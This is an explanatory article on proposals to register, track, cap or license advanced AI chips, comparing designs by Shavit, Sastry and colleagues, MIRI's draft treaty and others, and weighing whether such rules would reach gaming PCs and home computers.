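# Proposals to Track All Advanced GPUs and the Fear of Licensed Personal Computers

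## What it means to register, track, cap or license a chip

Training an advanced AI system takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and only a few companies make chips that do it fast enough. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Some people who regard advanced AI as a grave danger therefore want governments to keep a record of the chips, limit how many anyone may hold, or both. Open-source developers, people who train AI on scattered volunteer machines, and owners of powerful home computers object that rules written for data centers would also govern their hardware. The dispute exists largely because gaming PCs and AI data centers use closely related GPUs.

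### One kind of chip, two markets

A computer's main processor, the CPU, has relatively few cores, each designed to run a varied sequence of instructions quickly. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at the same time. Engineers designed GPUs this way for graphics. To draw one frame of a game, a computer must calculate the position of every corner of the shapes in the scene and the color of every pixel, and it can do most of those calculations at the same time.

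Neural networks, the technology behind current AI, need much the same thing. A network is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and running it means multiplying large grids of those numbers by the input. Training repeats this multiplication over huge quantities of text or images, adjusting the weights after each batch so that the output improves slightly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a nineteen-author survey of how governments could steer AI through its hardware, traces the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training.

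A consumer GPU, such as an Nvidia RTX card, is one sold for personal computers, mainly for games and graphics. An AI chip is a GPU or similar processor built for AI work in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU.

A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, by an employee of the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, describes gaming chips as similarly powerful to AI chips but with slower links to other chips. Gaming doesn't benefit from connecting a thousand GPUs, but the largest AI models don't fit on one chip, or even on a few. Developers spread a model over hundreds or thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results, and a slow connection slows all of them down.

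Memory also matters, because a chip with more of it can hold a bigger piece of a model. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and its 2024 update, the H200, has 141, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI hardware. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers travel from memory to the arithmetic units, determines how much of the time those units are in use. Chips of the H100's generation also cost far more than consumer cards, at an average of about $25,000 each. Epoch AI derives that average from sales figures given by Nvidia's chief executive, 4 million chips for $100 billion.

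Even so, definitions in the literature differ. Sastry and colleagues reserve "AI chip" for high-end, data-center-grade hardware aimed at AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the term to chips designed primarily for AI, but also allows that it may cover other hardware that someone could effectively repurpose. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so they regulate by total computing capacity instead.

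### From chips to FLOP

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Total FLOP measures how much computation went into training a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip works.

The format of the numbers affects the count of operations. Formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation, as Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* notes, and developers have been moving to shorter ones. To prevent developers from lowering their total by switching formats, Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or the equivalent number in the 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

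An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit operations instead, which makes one of Google's TPUv7 chips equal to about 2.3 H100s. Analysts use the unit to add up different kinds of chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the roughly 800,000 TPUs the chip designer Broadcom shipped in the third quarter amounted to 2 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on specification sheets, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ.

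Chips, speed and time together give training FLOP. Take sixteen H100s running for thirty days, and suppose that they achieve half their rated speed, the rate of use that Scher and colleagues assume in their own cost estimates:

$$16 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.5 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 2 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

That hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would take four years to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP, whereas a thousand H100s would take a little over three weeks. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, which would take the sixteen chips about sixteen years.

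A threshold is the amount of computing capacity or training computation above which a rule applies. Scher and colleagues use both kinds in their draft, which bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$, and also forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The hardware limit helps enforce the ban on large runs, because a cluster within the limit would need years to exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP. It helps much less in enforcing the lower threshold, which 16 H100s would cross in about two weeks.

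A cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one task. Sastry and colleagues apply the word to any computing power that works as a single system, even if the parts are far apart. The draft treaty counts chips as a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to share work. Total memory can also trigger the limit. Scher and colleagues chose these numbers partly to avoid covering ordinary people, and they note that an individual very rarely owns more than 16 H100-equivalents.

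### Seven measures, in order of intrusiveness

"Regulating chips" can mean anything from requiring a factory to record its sales to turning off a machine its owner has paid for. The table orders the options by how much power each would give an authority over the owner of a covered chip.

| Measure | Who carries the duty | What the chip's owner would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Record of first sale | Factory, chip designer or first seller | Little, beyond giving a name at purchase |
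| Reporting of resale | Each seller, including an individual who sells a used chip | A report to file when selling |
| Location checks | Data center or other owner; the chip designer, if the check is automatic | An address to declare, or a chip that reports its position |
| Inspection of use | Cloud company, data center or AI developer | Disclosure of some of what the chip computes |
| Cap on holdings | Owner; the factory, if the cap is on production | A limit on buying or connecting more |
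| Permission before purchase | Buyer, with the seller checking | An application that an official can refuse |
| Remote disablement | Chip designer, who builds the mechanism in | A chip that can stop working |

Recording the first sale is the easiest of these because so few firms make advanced AI chips. The Asterisk article counted fewer than two dozen facilities able to produce them in 2023 and noted that manufacturers already mark each chip with a number that is hard to remove. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that every chip factory register with an international body, log its production volumes and submit to surprise audits. Convergence Analysis, a research organization that assessed a possible American registry before the 2024 election, thought the government would need only two or three vendors to cooperate, since Nvidia and AMD held over 95% of the market.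 The number of vendors needed has probably grown, because Google and Broadcom have since decided to sell TPUs to outside companies.

A sales record is out of date once chips are resold, so most registry proposals also require reports of resale. Sastry and colleagues would have producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors could search for missing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would instead have chip owners and data center operators register what chips they have and where, and update the entry at every sale. It rates this scheme as highly feasible within a year. Convergence Analysis was less optimistic about requiring such reports worldwide. The US has precedents for making American firms report transfers of military goods, but none for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. To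 attempt this, it would have to drastically expand the rules by which it controls foreign products that depend on American technology. Resale is also the earliest point at which private individuals could have a duty of their own, if the registry covered the kinds of chips they own.

Location checks verify that a chip is still where the record puts it, through inspections or signals from the chip itself. A simpler approach is to register buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry that could include data centers without any AI chips, because operators might convert them later, and notes that a regulator can define "data center" quite broadly. According to AI Magazine's *The Chip Security Act and its Impact on the AI Sector*, the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security,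 the agency that enforces American export controls, when their chips had been diverted.

Inspection of use goes beyond who owns a chip and where it is, to what the owner does with it. In its mild form, cloud companies, which already bill by the chip-hour, verify customers' identities as banks do and report unusually large jobs. The Asterisk article describes a stricter version in which developers register a training run in advance and the chips occasionally store snapshots of their work, so inspectors can check the run against the declaration. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would have the hardware report its computation directly to an international agency as well as to its custodian. Sastry and colleagues think regulators could learn a lot without reading anyone's data, because a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic and one that trains a model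 typically does not. They also warn that clumsy monitoring could seriously harm privacy and human rights.

A cap can apply to owners, factories or the connections between chips. The 16-chip limit in the draft treaty applies to owners. Sastry and colleagues are unenthusiastic about a production quota on factories because it would raise prices, hurt buyers who already struggle to afford chips and discourage new factories, without giving the government any say over who gets the remaining chips. They also describe a cap on connections rather than purchases, under which chips would communicate at full speed only inside a preapproved group. A person could then own a powerful chip but could not join it to thousands of others.

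"License" causes the most confusion, because a government can license an activity or an object. The approval in the draft treaty is for a training run. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), a bill offered to American lawmakers, lists permits and hardware monitoring as separate policies. Fewer proposals in this literature require permission to buy the hardware itself. One example is the "compute reserve" sketched by Sastry and colleagues, in which governments would buy up most new cutting-edge AI chips and release them gradually. The operator could refuse to sell or lease large numbers of chips to buyers it had not vetted.

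If chips could be disabled remotely, their owners would need ongoing permission to use them. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip that carries a signed digital certificate, which a regulator renews periodically; if the certificate expires, the chip slows down or stops. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a fuller design with a tamper-detecting enclosure, a secure processor and a self-disablement mechanism. Sastry and colleagues call such enforcement highly speculative and warn that a hostile party who gained control of the mechanism could shut down computing infrastructure. The draft Chip Security Act excludes consumer hardware and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

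### Tracking every GPU and licensing computers

Each measure in the table also has a scope, the set of chips it covers, which a government can choose separately. It could record the sale of every GPU in the world, gaming cards included, without restricting anyone, or it could require permits for a few hundred giant data centers without regulating home computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call to track all GPUs sold has a wide scope, but tracking is at the mild end of the table. Licensing personal computers would have an equally wide scope and would also require buyers to get permission before purchase. Neither Sastry and colleagues nor Scher and colleagues propose that, and Sastry and colleagues advise governments to exclude consumer-grade hardware as far as possible.

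The two demands are different, and the dispute is over whether the first leads to the second. Convergence Analysis, which was broadly favorable to a registry, found that registration would not by itself restrict anyone, but that a registry would make later restrictions, such as limits on an organization's computing power, "more feasible to implement". That is a good reason to build the registry early for somebody who thinks such limits may become necessary, but an owner of a home machine can read it as a warning, because a government that knows where every GPU is already has much of what it needs to restrict them. Whether it would do so depends on how narrowly a rule can define the chips it covers, and on whether anything would later lower the threshold.

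## The case for a registry of advanced AI chips

### "Track all GPUs sold"

This demand comes from an article Eliezer Yudkowsky published in TIME in March 2023. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was answering an open letter that asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. He thought six months was far too short because learning to make superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, and humanity would not survive a failed first attempt.

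Yudkowsky therefore asked for much more. New large training runs would stop everywhere, with no end date and no exceptions for governments or militaries. The owners of large GPU clusters would shut them down. Governments would cap the computation anyone could use to train a system and lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms get the same result from less computation. International agreements would keep the forbidden work from moving abroad. The sentence about tracking comes next. Directly after it, he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, which DatacenterDynamics put in its headline.

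In this plan, tracking is fairly clearly meant to help governments find clusters to shut down. Sales records would show who was buying enough GPUs to build one. But Yudkowsky did not specify who would keep the records, whether they would cover resales, or whether "all" included the cards in gaming PCs.

Taken literally, it does. The surrounding sentences suggest something narrower, since he describes large GPU clusters as the computer farms where companies refine the most powerful AIs. His institute's 2025 draft treaty, with its 16-chip limit, is also narrower. But the falling ceiling favors the literal reading, because someone who expects the permitted amount of computation to keep shrinking has a reason to want records of smaller hardware too.

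### Why track chips and not code

Most researchers who have designed chip registries in detail don't ask for a worldwide halt. They start from what goes into an AI system, which Sastry and colleagues list as data, algorithms and computing power, plus skilled people to combine them.

Once data, algorithms or trained models are published, anyone can copy them with almost no effort, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may monitor or direct skilled people, and nobody has a good way to measure how much a given researcher contributes.

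A chip is in one place at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Its speed is known, so a regulator who can count chips can also add up their computing power. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Sastry and colleagues think it would be very hard for anyone to build a secret factory that makes untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art.

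A regulator who knows how many chips a company owns can estimate the largest training run the company could have done on them. If the registry lists 500 H100s under a company's name, those chips running at half their rated speed would perform about $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in a year. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which this company would need about two and a half years to perform. If it announces a comparable model after six months, it rented chips, found a much more efficient method, or has chips that the registry doesn't list.

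Looking for large data centers is a weaker substitute for a registry. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers of the largest size class existed in 2023, and anyone can spot them from the air. But most large data centers hold ordinary computing equipment, and aerial photographs don't show which ones hold AI chips.

All of this concerns training. Regulators could instead police the use of finished models, but running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and there may be thousands of copies. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the Harvard researcher Yonadav Shavit writes that exhaustive enforcement would require governments to monitor how people use their own computers, which he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He wants to regulate the creation of the most dangerous models so that this monitoring isn't needed. That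 leaves a large gap, because if a dangerous model's weights get out, people can run it on consumer GPUs, which a registry of data-center chips wouldn't track.

Shavit also argues that if a government could check what buyers did with advanced chips, it could let more of them buy, an argument that should appeal to people who distrust regulation. The same chips can train a medical model or a tool for criminals, and the two training runs look identical from the outside. A government that can't tell them apart may restrict both. Shavit thinks the US was already starting to do this in October 2022, when it stopped sales of high-performance chips to China, partly out of concern about weapons and human rights abuses.

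### Shavit's directory of chip owners

Shavit designed a three-part system to let a government verify that nobody had used a large number of AI chips to break an agreed rule on training, without forcing companies to reveal their data or models. The registry is the third part.

The first part is on the chip. At random moments, built-in software copies whatever portion of the neural network is in the chip's memory and stores a hash of the copy, a short string that practically no other data would produce. The second part is at the data center, where the developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the weights. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the record of the run that led to it. To test whether the record is genuine, the two sides repeat a few short stretches of the training on computers they both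 trust. They can then check the record against the rules.

Inspectors don't have time to examine every chip, so they take a random sample. If a fraction $q$ of a company's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, the chance that $n$ chips picked at random all lack it is $(1-q)^n$. To catch the run with probability $p$, inspectors need

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

Shavit works this out for several models, including PaLM, which Google trained with about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A run of that size, spread over a year, would occupy about 82 H100s. If the company owns 1,000 H100s, $q$ is a little under 8%, because a few of the 82 won't have stored a copy recently. Inspectors who check 29 chips in the year then have a 90% chance of catching the run. If the company owns 100,000, they have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

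The calculation fails if inspectors don't know how many chips the company has. If it trained the model on another 82 chips that nobody had recorded, inspectors could examine all 1,000 declared chips and find nothing. So the third part of Shavit's proposal is a "chip-owner directory". An international group of governments would start it at the factories, counting chips as they leave the production line. Packaging plants are more numerous and harder to watch, so each company that handles the chips would be responsible for any that went missing in its hands. The directory would link each chip's serial number to its owner, who would report if the chip broke or changed hands. Sampling would also test the directory, because an owner who had secretly sold a chip couldn't show it to the inspector.

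Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could catch training runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, had 280 inspectors in 2021. He assumed there would be 10 million chips worldwide, more than five times the 2022 stock. The number of inspections needed to catch runs of a given size rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips, so if the stock grew past 10 million, the chip inspectorate would need more staff or would have to look only for larger runs. Shavit expected the latter to be acceptable because he assumed the runs of greatest concern would keep growing.

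The first two parts have bigger difficulties. No one has a proven method for telling a genuine training record from a forged one, and researchers have already fooled an earlier version of the test. AI chips also do unrelated work such as climate modeling, and since no simple check separates that from training, Shavit would have to leave some chips out of the logging. The directory would be useful without either part, because governments would still know who owned how many chips.

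Waiting to create a registry would make it less effective, however. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible to locate. Inspectors can't reliably detect training runs small enough to use only those chips. The chips matter less as they become obsolete, but every unrecorded sale adds to their number.

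### Other designs, and the American interest in smuggling

Sastry and colleagues also describe a registry, but only as one option, and the nineteen authors say they disagree about which options are desirable. The registry would cover only new, cutting-edge chips intended for AI supercomputers. Manufacturers would add a physical identifier to each chip, possibly a hard-to-fake fingerprint based on the chip's own irregularities.

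They also list questions that governments should answer before committing to a registry: which privacy interests it would infringe, what a corrupt or oppressive government could do with the information, and how far the registry could exempt small buyers. They add that governments already keep similar records. An American business that receives more than $10,000 in cash, for example, must report it to the tax authorities. An H100 costs well over that amount and a gaming card well under it, so a registry could use a similar threshold and exempt almost everyone. By their estimate, data-center AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The AI boom has surely raised those shares, but from a very low base.

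The Asterisk article borrows much of its framework from Shavit but allows for more flexibility in who runs the registry. A government agency would most likely run it, but an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do so. The article cites registries of fissile material, company shares and cars as precedents. The car example is less reassuring than fissile material, which few people will ever own. Opponents of chip registration could cite it too, since car registration covers most households and an owner who lets it lapse can lose the right to drive the car on public roads.

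*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* limits the registry to tracking chip supply, and other bodies would use its data for compliance checks and sanctions. A chip would qualify by its score on standard benchmarks such as MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware. This rule is simple to administer, but speed tests don't distinguish chips meant for data centers from those meant for gaming PCs, so the registry's scope would depend entirely on the qualifying score.

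Cheng (2024), in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, outlined a registry for the United States on behalf of Convergence Analysis. He used as precedents the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military goods, and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers foreign products that depend on American technology. A foreign company that refused to report a resale could lose its access to American chips, and Cheng expected allies to object to this. He thought a president could order the Bureau of Industry and Security to set up a registry without waiting for Congress, although the bureau would struggle to enforce it without more money. Unlike Shavit, he expected the policy to rely on paperwork and leave out security features on the chip, because they are difficult to build and owners could probably get around them.

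The motive in Washington has more to do with China than with runaway AI. Cheng thought a registry was one of the most likely next steps in the effort to stop smuggling, and the evidence that smuggling is serious has grown since. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that smugglers have probably moved enough chips to significantly undermine the export controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks under the Chip Security Act, cites an estimate of 140,000 advanced chips diverted to China in 2024. If those were all H100s in one cluster, they could perform about $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in a month, roughly nine times the figure for GPT-4. The chips are of different types and in many hands, so this is an upper bound, but it shows how much computing power can go missing when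 nobody has to report a resale. A registry would help investigators find out who last had a missing chip, but not where it is now.

### Model bills and campaigns

Advocates have also put hardware rules into draft laws. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) combined permits with hardware monitoring, and its 2025 successor keeps both. The Center for AI Policy (2025) also listed "hardware security requirements" for the second bill and said the framework was for the most powerful AI systems.

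The 2024 bill would sort AI systems into tiers of concern, according to the blogger thezvi's clause-by-clause reading in *RTFB*. A system trained with less than $10^{24}$ FLOP would start in the lowest tier, which carries no restrictions. Above that, developers would have to register their training plans in advance and test the system every month. For "high-concern" systems, they would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the model weights and deployment. Each hardware permit would cover one collection of machines, and an owner who substantially changes that collection would have to apply again. Officials would judge the application on how well the owner checks customers' identities and protects the machines from hackers and thieves.

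A hobbyist training a model from scratch would be far from needing a permit, since one H100 at half speed would take about 64 years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. But the permit for model weights could affect home users. If officials classed an open-weight model as high-concern, anyone who had downloaded it would need permission to keep it, whatever hardware they used. So a bill can exempt home computers from its hardware rules and still regulate what people store on them. Officials would also consider the applicant's reputation, which thezvi worried would let them favor insiders and shut out newcomers. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejected the scheme as an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint".

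The Future of Life Institute, which organized the six-month letter, has made a request closer to Shavit's. It wants developers of advanced AI to be required to use chips with secure hardware, and exporters to need a license to send high-end chips to restricted countries. Both rules would apply to companies that train AI or export chips on a large scale.

The designs differ most in how they treat a person who buys a single chip:

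| Proposal | Who reports | Chips in scope | One gaming card | One data-center chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Unspecified | "All GPUs sold" | Covered, if "all" is literal | Covered |
| Shavit | Factories, then each holder | Data-center chips such as the H100 | Outside | Governments may exempt individuals while they buy only a small share |
| Sastry and colleagues | Producers, sellers, resellers | New cutting-edge chips for AI supercomputers | Outside | An open question |
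| Asterisk | Unspecified; the registry lists each owner | Chips used to train frontier models | Outside | Listed, but only large owners declare training runs |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Manufacturers and suppliers | Chips that pass a benchmark | Depends on the passing score | The manufacturer reports the sale |
| Convergence Analysis | Vendors, then parties to a transfer | High-end AI chips | Outside | Depends on any exemption for small transfers |
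| Center for AI Policy, 2024 bill | Applicants for a hardware permit | Hardware for high-concern AI | Outside, unless it serves such a system | Outside, unless it serves such a system |

### One chip, from factory to resale

A registry that combined these designs would track an H100 from manufacture through use. International monitors would watch the TSMC factory that makes the chip and add it to the count. The packaging plant that joins the chip to its memory would have to explain if it disappeared there. Nvidia would enter the finished chip's serial number in the registry with the name of the buyer, a company that builds servers. That company would sell the server to a cloud provider and report the sale. The cloud provider would be the registered owner for the next few years, and once or twice an inspector might pick this chip from the list and ask to see it.

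Then the cloud provider replaces its equipment and sells the server to a university, which becomes the new owner in the registry. After two more years the university sells the parts, and a hobbyist buys the H100 to run AI models at home. The Asterisk design would add the hobbyist's name to the registry, while Shavit's would allow governments to remove the chip at this point, since individuals buy so few of these chips.

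A gaming card from the same period would need much less tracking. Its GPU may come from the same company's factories, where monitors might have to count it to confirm that it isn't an AI chip. But when a shop sells the card to a customer, nobody has to file anything. The shop would have to report the sale only under a literal reading of Yudkowsky's demand.

If hobbyists can buy an H100 without registering it, a smuggler can recruit a few hundred people to buy one each, and none of those chips will be tracked. Shavit's exemption for individuals works only while their purchases remain a small share of the total, and a government that found smugglers using it would have an obvious reason to end it. Ending it would add every private owner of a data-center chip to the registry, but would not by itself add owners of gaming cards, unless enough gaming cards together could do the same work.

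## Two plans to limit AI computing worldwide

A registry records who has which chips. Two proposals would also limit what people may train on those chips and where they may keep them, in as many countries as will join. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its draft agreement in November 2025 and an informal summary in May 2026. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026.

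MIRI wants to halt progress toward superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, which could be decades. The AI Futures Project would let progress continue at a speed that the US and China set together, with superintelligence arriving around 2040. Both plans would require the US and Chinese governments to find nearly all of the world's AI chips.

### How MIRI's agreement would limit training

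Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop. They admit that stopping would mean people go without some useful AI, the US gives up its lead, and governments might abuse the new monitoring powers. They still think racing is more likely than stopping to end in authoritarian rule, because victory could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

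The US and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, to which they could add other countries. A technical body would track chips, inspect data centers and revise the limits, subject to a veto by either government. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That draft proposed a fifteen-member council that would decide most questions by majority vote. Scher and colleagues preferred a small council because it could change the rules more easily.

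The limits on training depend on how many FLOP a run uses:

| Threshold | What applies above it | Time 16 H100s need to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | About a week |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | Ban on further training of models that existed before the agreement | About ten weeks |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | Ban on all training | About two years |

These times assume, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips run at half their rated speed and use 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, each run would take twice as long.

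Nobody has to report anything below $10^{22}$ FLOP. A single H100 would take about four months to reach that threshold. MIRI's *Summary* puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a typical home computer would take roughly one to three years.

For training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP, the technical body would receive the training code, an estimate of the total FLOP and supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. MIRI describes 16 H100s as about the size of a well-funded university lab's cluster. Such a lab would therefore need both inspectors' approval for any training run that kept its whole cluster busy for much more than a week.

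The limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a finished model, for example to make it better at mathematics. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using those models, so they try only to prevent large modifications, and someone who had downloaded a model could keep running it at home.

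The limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP is below the $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms could make smaller runs dangerous. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

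Better algorithms could eventually defeat any limit on FLOP, so the agreement also restricts research. MIRI lists decentralized training and more efficient AI chips among the restricted subjects. The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website also includes training methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". Under that version, officials would either monitor or ban each line of restricted research, and governments would have to penalize people who taught or published banned research. A developer could legally own a powerful home computer and still be penalized for publishing a better way to train models on it.

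### The 16-chip limit and the eight-GPU figure

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Each government would list the chips in these clusters by type, location and, where possible, serial number, and update the list every 90 days.

Private owners could keep their chips, and a large data center could stay where it was. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to send it to a larger data center and use it over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way. They also mention eminent domain, the US government's power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation.

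If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, other governments could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force against the facility. The plan still allows the airstrike on a rogue data center that Yudkowsky proposed, but except in emergencies, a government would first have to exhaust the alternatives. It would also have to explain its reasons publicly, minimize harm to others and end the attack once the forbidden work stopped.

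The limit of 16 is a compromise between what inspectors can find and what a hidden cluster could do. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. But a hidden cluster of 100 H100s could exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP in about four months, so they set the limit lower, though they admit it will be hard to enforce.

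MIRI says its thresholds are meant to prevent the training of superintelligence while "excluding most household and personal use". By MIRI's ratio, 16 H100s are equivalent to 48 to 160 consumer PCs, and almost no household has close to that many.

A game studio with 150 good PCs in one building might, however, have a cluster above the limit, since being in the same place is enough to make the PCs a cluster. Scher and colleagues say that a cluster above the limit needs monitoring if its chips could be configured to train or run AI. They accept that this would cover some military computers that have nothing to do with AI, and the same reasoning would apply to the studio.

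The claim that MIRI wants to ban owning more than eight GPUs is a version of a proposal in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which suggested a limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs. The annotated draft on the book's website sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which a note describes as twice the book's "clearly-safe limit".

Some readers took the eight GPUs to be gaming cards. A limit of eight gaming cards would affect enthusiasts with several machines and people who once mined cryptocurrency at home. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025 and have the capacity of 24 to 80 consumer PCs, so the proposed limit was far above what most people own. The mistake is understandable because "GPU" is the ordinary word for a gaming card, and Yudkowsky had used it without qualification in TIME.

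### Selling one chip under MIRI's agreement

Despite the 16-chip limit, someone who owns a single AI chip might need approval to sell it. Article VI of the draft prohibits selling or transferring AI chips unless the technical body authorizes and tracks the transaction, although approval is the default among member countries. Article V requires governments to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, including domestic ones, and to wait for approval. Neither article sets a minimum number of chips. Taken literally, they would require an international body to approve a hobbyist's sale of a used H100 to a neighbor.

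Under the much more lenient accompanying notes, governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, to notice anyone assembling a large cluster from loose chips. Scher and colleagues considered formal registration of all such chips but decided against it. They expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for once governments have cataloged the large clusters, and they think whistleblowers would help expose new clusters. The hobbyist's H100 is only one H100-equivalent, so nobody would have to monitor its sale under the notes. Negotiators of a real treaty would have to choose between this rule and the stricter one.

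Under Article VI, monitors would track every newly made AI chip until someone installed it in a declared cluster. A person could keep an old H100 at home under the 16-chip limit, but this wording leaves no obvious way to buy a new one for home use.

What the sales rules cover therefore depends on the definition of "AI chip". The draft lists GPUs, TPUs and NPUs as examples, and its wording may also cover repurposed hardware. An NPU is a small AI processor found in many recent phones and laptops. On the broadest reading, the rules would apply to gaming cards and phones, and shops could no longer stock new ones.

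Scher and colleagues plainly don't intend that. They say smartphone chips are easy to tell apart from AI chips, and the draft leaves sales of other advanced chips between member countries unrestricted. But they leave the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex they haven't written, which would determine whether a high-end gaming card counts as one.

MIRI suggests that governments work toward the full agreement in stages. The US and China would first track AI hardware and research at home and share limited information. They would later tell each other about major training runs, then negotiate limits, and finally turn those limits into an international agreement. In this plan, tracking does lead to restrictions, as some people suspect, and MIRI says so openly. But the final restrictions apply to large clusters, large training runs and research, and the draft doesn't require a license to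 own a personal computer.

### Plan A

*AI 2040* (2026), the AI Futures Project's plan, is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, as Rodriguez and Cox note in introducing an interview about the new plan. In *AI 2040*, the US and China make a deal in the late 2020s that prevents both outcomes.

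Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to Plan A, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He is not one of the plan's listed authors and speaks only for himself. The plan's details may change, since the Japanese website Timewell (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project was still making corrections in late September.

The deal has to work even if each country expects the other to cheat. Alexander says the supply of new chips is easy to control because so few companies design or make them. The two governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors would check that they obeyed.

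Existing chips would be slightly harder to find. Most are in data centers that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and governments would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments would find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

The chips would then go to licensed data centers, which the plan calls "whitesites", and each country's auditors could inspect the other's sites. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. He has recently recommended grants to organizations developing it, so he knows the field but also has a stake in its success. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for the most secure monitoring built into chips, and would rely on human inspectors until then. The estimates are for different equipment, so both may be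 right.

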